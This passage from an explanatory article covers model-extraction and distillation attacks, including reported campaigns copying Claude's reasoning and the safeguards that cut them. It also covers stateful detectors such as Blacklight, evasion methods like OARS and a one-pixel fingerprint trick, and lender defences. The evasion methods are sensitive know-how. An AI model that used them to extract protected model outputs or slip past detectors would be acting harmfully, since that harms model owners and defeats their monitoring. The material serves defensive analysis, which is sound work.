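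Other campaigns used each account much less. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, fewer than many honest users make. The requests came from real customers, so their content also looked ordinary.

Another company, SenseTime, used transcripts that resellers had saved from other people's conversations with Claude. A company can buy such transcripts without querying the model, so limits on its accounts can't stop it from getting them.

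Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified those companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

### The response to the copying campaigns

Anthropic looked for signs that connected the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. A prompt that looks harmless on its own becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together instead of banning them one by one. It could also ask users it suspected to prove their identity.

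In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new measures had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language summary of the post for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the measures fall into three groups:

- Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes before its answer. API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which attackers had done to get at the reasoning.
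- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Since 24 September, they also pay for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. An account working at the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day would make about 70 exchanges in two hours.

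The reduction of 90 to 99 percent refers to the model's reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", the pieces of text that make up that reasoning. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Attackers can also still train on Claude's final answers and on summaries of its reasoning. In a test that 许 describes, a model trained on summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning still scored 71.8 percent on a programming benchmark, compared with 80.4 percent for one trained on the full reasoning.

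OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, described an operation that began in early July and tried to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who makes millions of attempts could succeed thousands of times, so the company still has to detect the campaign.

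These defences also cause problems for honest customers. 许 reports that some developers had to update their software to work with Anthropic's restrictions, and that a few legitimate users pay for requests the classifier wrongly blocks. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O’Shei objects to any hiding of the model's reasoning, because users pay for it and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

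The defences can also divert attackers to other targets. Anthropic says another Chinese company, Zhipu, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's best-protected public model and targeted an older Claude model and a competitor's model instead.

A bank could copy parts of this response, such as looking for payment details that several applicants share. But the largest reported gain came from withholding the reasoning, a by-product that users can do without. A bank can likewise withhold its classifier's score, but it still has to tell applicants whether it approved the loan.

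### Recognising a search in progress

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find the series of similar inputs that a search by trial and error produces. In the loan example, the attacker submits applications that differ only in income. In a label-only attack on an image, the attacker submits many slightly altered copies of one picture.

An early version, published in 2020, compared queries from the same account, so attackers could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compares each query with queries from everyone. Storing and comparing every image in full would be slow, so it makes fingerprints:

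1. It rounds each pixel value coarsely. With steps of 50, for example, values of 112, 118 and 131 all become 2, and small changes usually disappear.
2. It cuts the list of rounded values into short windows and converts each window into a code. Identical windows get identical codes.
3. It compares a selection of the codes with a database of earlier ones. If too many match, it flags the query.

Similar queries can also be honest. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on pictures from fixed cameras, which repeatedly show the same background. They also proposed a detector that adds a second step, checking how the model's score changes over a series of similar queries. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expected the scores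 for fixed-camera pictures to vary without a trend. The detector applies a standard statistical test for such dependence to any group of at least 15 similar queries, and can do so even if the service hides its scores from users.

The table shows how many series of 50 ImageNet-sized pictures each detector flagged, out of 100 of each kind.

| Series | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
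|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photos | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photo with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight to avoid false alarms made it miss more than half the attacks. A harder test mixed attack queries into a stream of other images. On ImageNet, the default version of Blacklight caught 91 percent of the attack queries, with a false-alarm rate of 42 percent. The new detector caught 100 percent after rounding, with a false-alarm rate of 6 percent.

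Even 6 percent could be too much for a busy service. If it is the share of honest queries that the detector flags, and one query in 1,000 belongs to an attack, then 100,000 queries include 100 from attackers and produce about 6,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real. (Lee and colleagues define the rate in two ways. In one place it is the share of honest queries flagged, and in another it is the share of flagged queries that were honest.)

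The detector may also be too slow to catch attacks that need few queries. On average, it identified attacks after about 20 queries on small images and 45 on ImageNet photos, but the tests used older attacks, such as HopSkipJump, that need thousands of queries. Liu and colleagues' newer attack averaged about 20 queries when it succeeded against commercial image services, and the loan applicant needed 25.

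For a lender, similarity is an even weaker sign of an attack. Thousands of honest applicants have similar incomes and debts, and someone who corrects a mistake on a refused application and resubmits it looks much like someone testing the model's boundary.

### Searches designed to avoid detection

Once attackers know how a detector measures similarity, they can make their queries look different to it. The best-known method is OARS, published in 2023. It tests the detector to find how much random change a query needs to avoid a match, then adds that much to each query in an existing attack.

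Lee and colleagues tried OARS against the default version of Blacklight on 20 ImageNet photos. It succeeded on 35 percent of them when combined with HopSkipJump and 55 percent when combined with the Boundary Attack. The successful attacks averaged about 23,000 queries with HopSkipJump and 41,000 with the Boundary Attack, so the detector still slowed them. OARS never succeeded on smaller images.

The researchers also found a simpler way to evade Blacklight that needed little testing of the detector. Fingerprints match only if every rounded value in a window is the same, so an attacker can usually avoid a match by changing one pixel per window enough to alter its rounded value. The altered image still looks like the earlier ones to a person.

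The new detector rounds more coarsely and adds secret random numbers to the rounding, so an attacker can't easily predict which changes will alter a fingerprint. Gmail's file-type model uses a secret key for a similar reason. OARS did not succeed against the new detector's fingerprint step on any photo within 50,000 queries.

That is encouraging, but the designers ran the test themselves, using 20 photos from each of two collections. Nobody in these tests tried to hide the drift in the scores that the second step is meant to detect. Published detectors have failed before when other researchers designed attacks for them. The detector also discards its oldest records to save memory, so an attacker might evade it by spreading queries over weeks.

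Stateful detection is also of little use against an attacker who searches on a surrogate and submits one finished input.

### Can queries alone reveal that someone is copying a model?

To train a surrogate, an attacker can collect dissimilar inputs, such as ordinary photos or realistic loan applications, and submit them in random order. If these inputs have the same distribution as honest users' queries, no test of their content can tell the two apart.

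Detection is still useful because it keeps the attacker from freely choosing the most informative queries. In the loan example, binary search located the income boundary to within 0.1 in 8 queries. An attacker submitting random incomes between 3 and 19 would need about 320 queries before the nearest decline and the nearest approval were typically within 0.1 of each other.

Some attackers may be able to evade detectors that examine only the pattern of a client's queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer proved that, for models that a decision tree of manageable size can represent, no efficient detector of this kind can both let honest clients query freely and guarantee that it stops extraction. The attacker in the proof chooses queries that are useful to someone who holds a secret key but look like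 honest queries to any efficient test. The result assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is very hard to solve.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a detector can still catch many real attackers. The companies that copied Claude sent repetitive prompts, and Anthropic also used evidence the theorem doesn't cover, such as payment details and IP addresses. To detect careful copying, a model's owner needs this kind of evidence about who is sending the prompts.

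### Copying your own model first

An owner who can't rule out copying can find out how much a copy would reveal. Hall recommends that owners train surrogates on their own model's inputs and predictions, as an attacker would. They can then check how closely different types of surrogate match the model and what someone could learn from them. A linear surrogate shows which features push the score up or down. A small decision tree may show a simple rule for getting approved, or for impersonating a customer the model favours.

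The lender in the loan example could run this test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers, with and without scores or refusal letters, to see which disclosure helps an attacker most. It should also train some of the surrogates only on data an outsider could get, because using the lender's own records would make copying look easier than it is.

The lender's model may be vulnerable even if the surrogates have low fidelity. Sethi and Kantardzic's surrogate for network-intrusion data was inaccurate, yet the target accepted most of the inputs designed using it. The lender should therefore design applications using each surrogate, submit them to its own model, and count the approvals.

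### Defences that work on an attacker who knows the rule

Even if the audit shows that anyone could copy the model in an afternoon, the lender can still stop applications with false information by checking what they contain. If it takes the card balance from a credit bureau and the income from payslips, the attacker's best application fails because the applicant earns 3, not 3.4. An applicant who knows the exact weights can still reach the threshold of 2 honestly, by paying off the card, which reduces their debt as the lender wanted, and waiting eight months until they have lived at their address for one and two-thirds years.

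Checks cost money and delay honest applicants, and criminals can forge documents. The fraudsters who targeted the Chinese invoicing system used deepfakes to pass a check for a live person. Other inputs can't be checked against an independent record. A mail filter, for example, can't look up whether the words in an e-mail are true, although it can check who sent it.

Frequent retraining makes an attacker's knowledge out of date. If a lender accepts one application a day from each person and changes its model every week, the 25-query search runs across at least three changes. The attacker may combine answers from different models and infer a boundary that none of them has. Retraining also blocks some inputs the attacker has already prepared, especially those that only just cross the boundary. But it helps only if the boundary moves where the attacker is working, which was the weakness in Proofpoint's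 argument about its rule updates. An applicant who copied a comfortably approved customer would probably still succeed. The lender also has to test each new version, and honest applicants may get different answers from one week to the next.

Adversarial training leaves a model's decision boundary as easy to map as before, but makes it harder to reach with a small change to an input, as Yuan and colleagues showed in tests on small images. Fu and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and often works poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

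Several independent checks force the attacker to satisfy more than one rule. If a fraudulent payment has a 60 percent chance of passing the first check, 20 percent of passing the second and 10 percent of passing the third, only 1.2 percent of such payments pass all three. If the attacker can't tell which check blocked the payment, as with Facebook's layers, it is also harder to learn from failures. One of Hall's proposals applies this principle by having the owner run a simple, well-understood model alongside the complex one and investigate any input on which they strongly disagree.

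The multiplication works only if the checks fail for different reasons. An input that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data, so a second model adds less protection than a check of the sender's identity or a phone call to the customer. False alarms also add up. If each of three independent checks stops 2 percent of honest payments, together they stop almost 6 percent.
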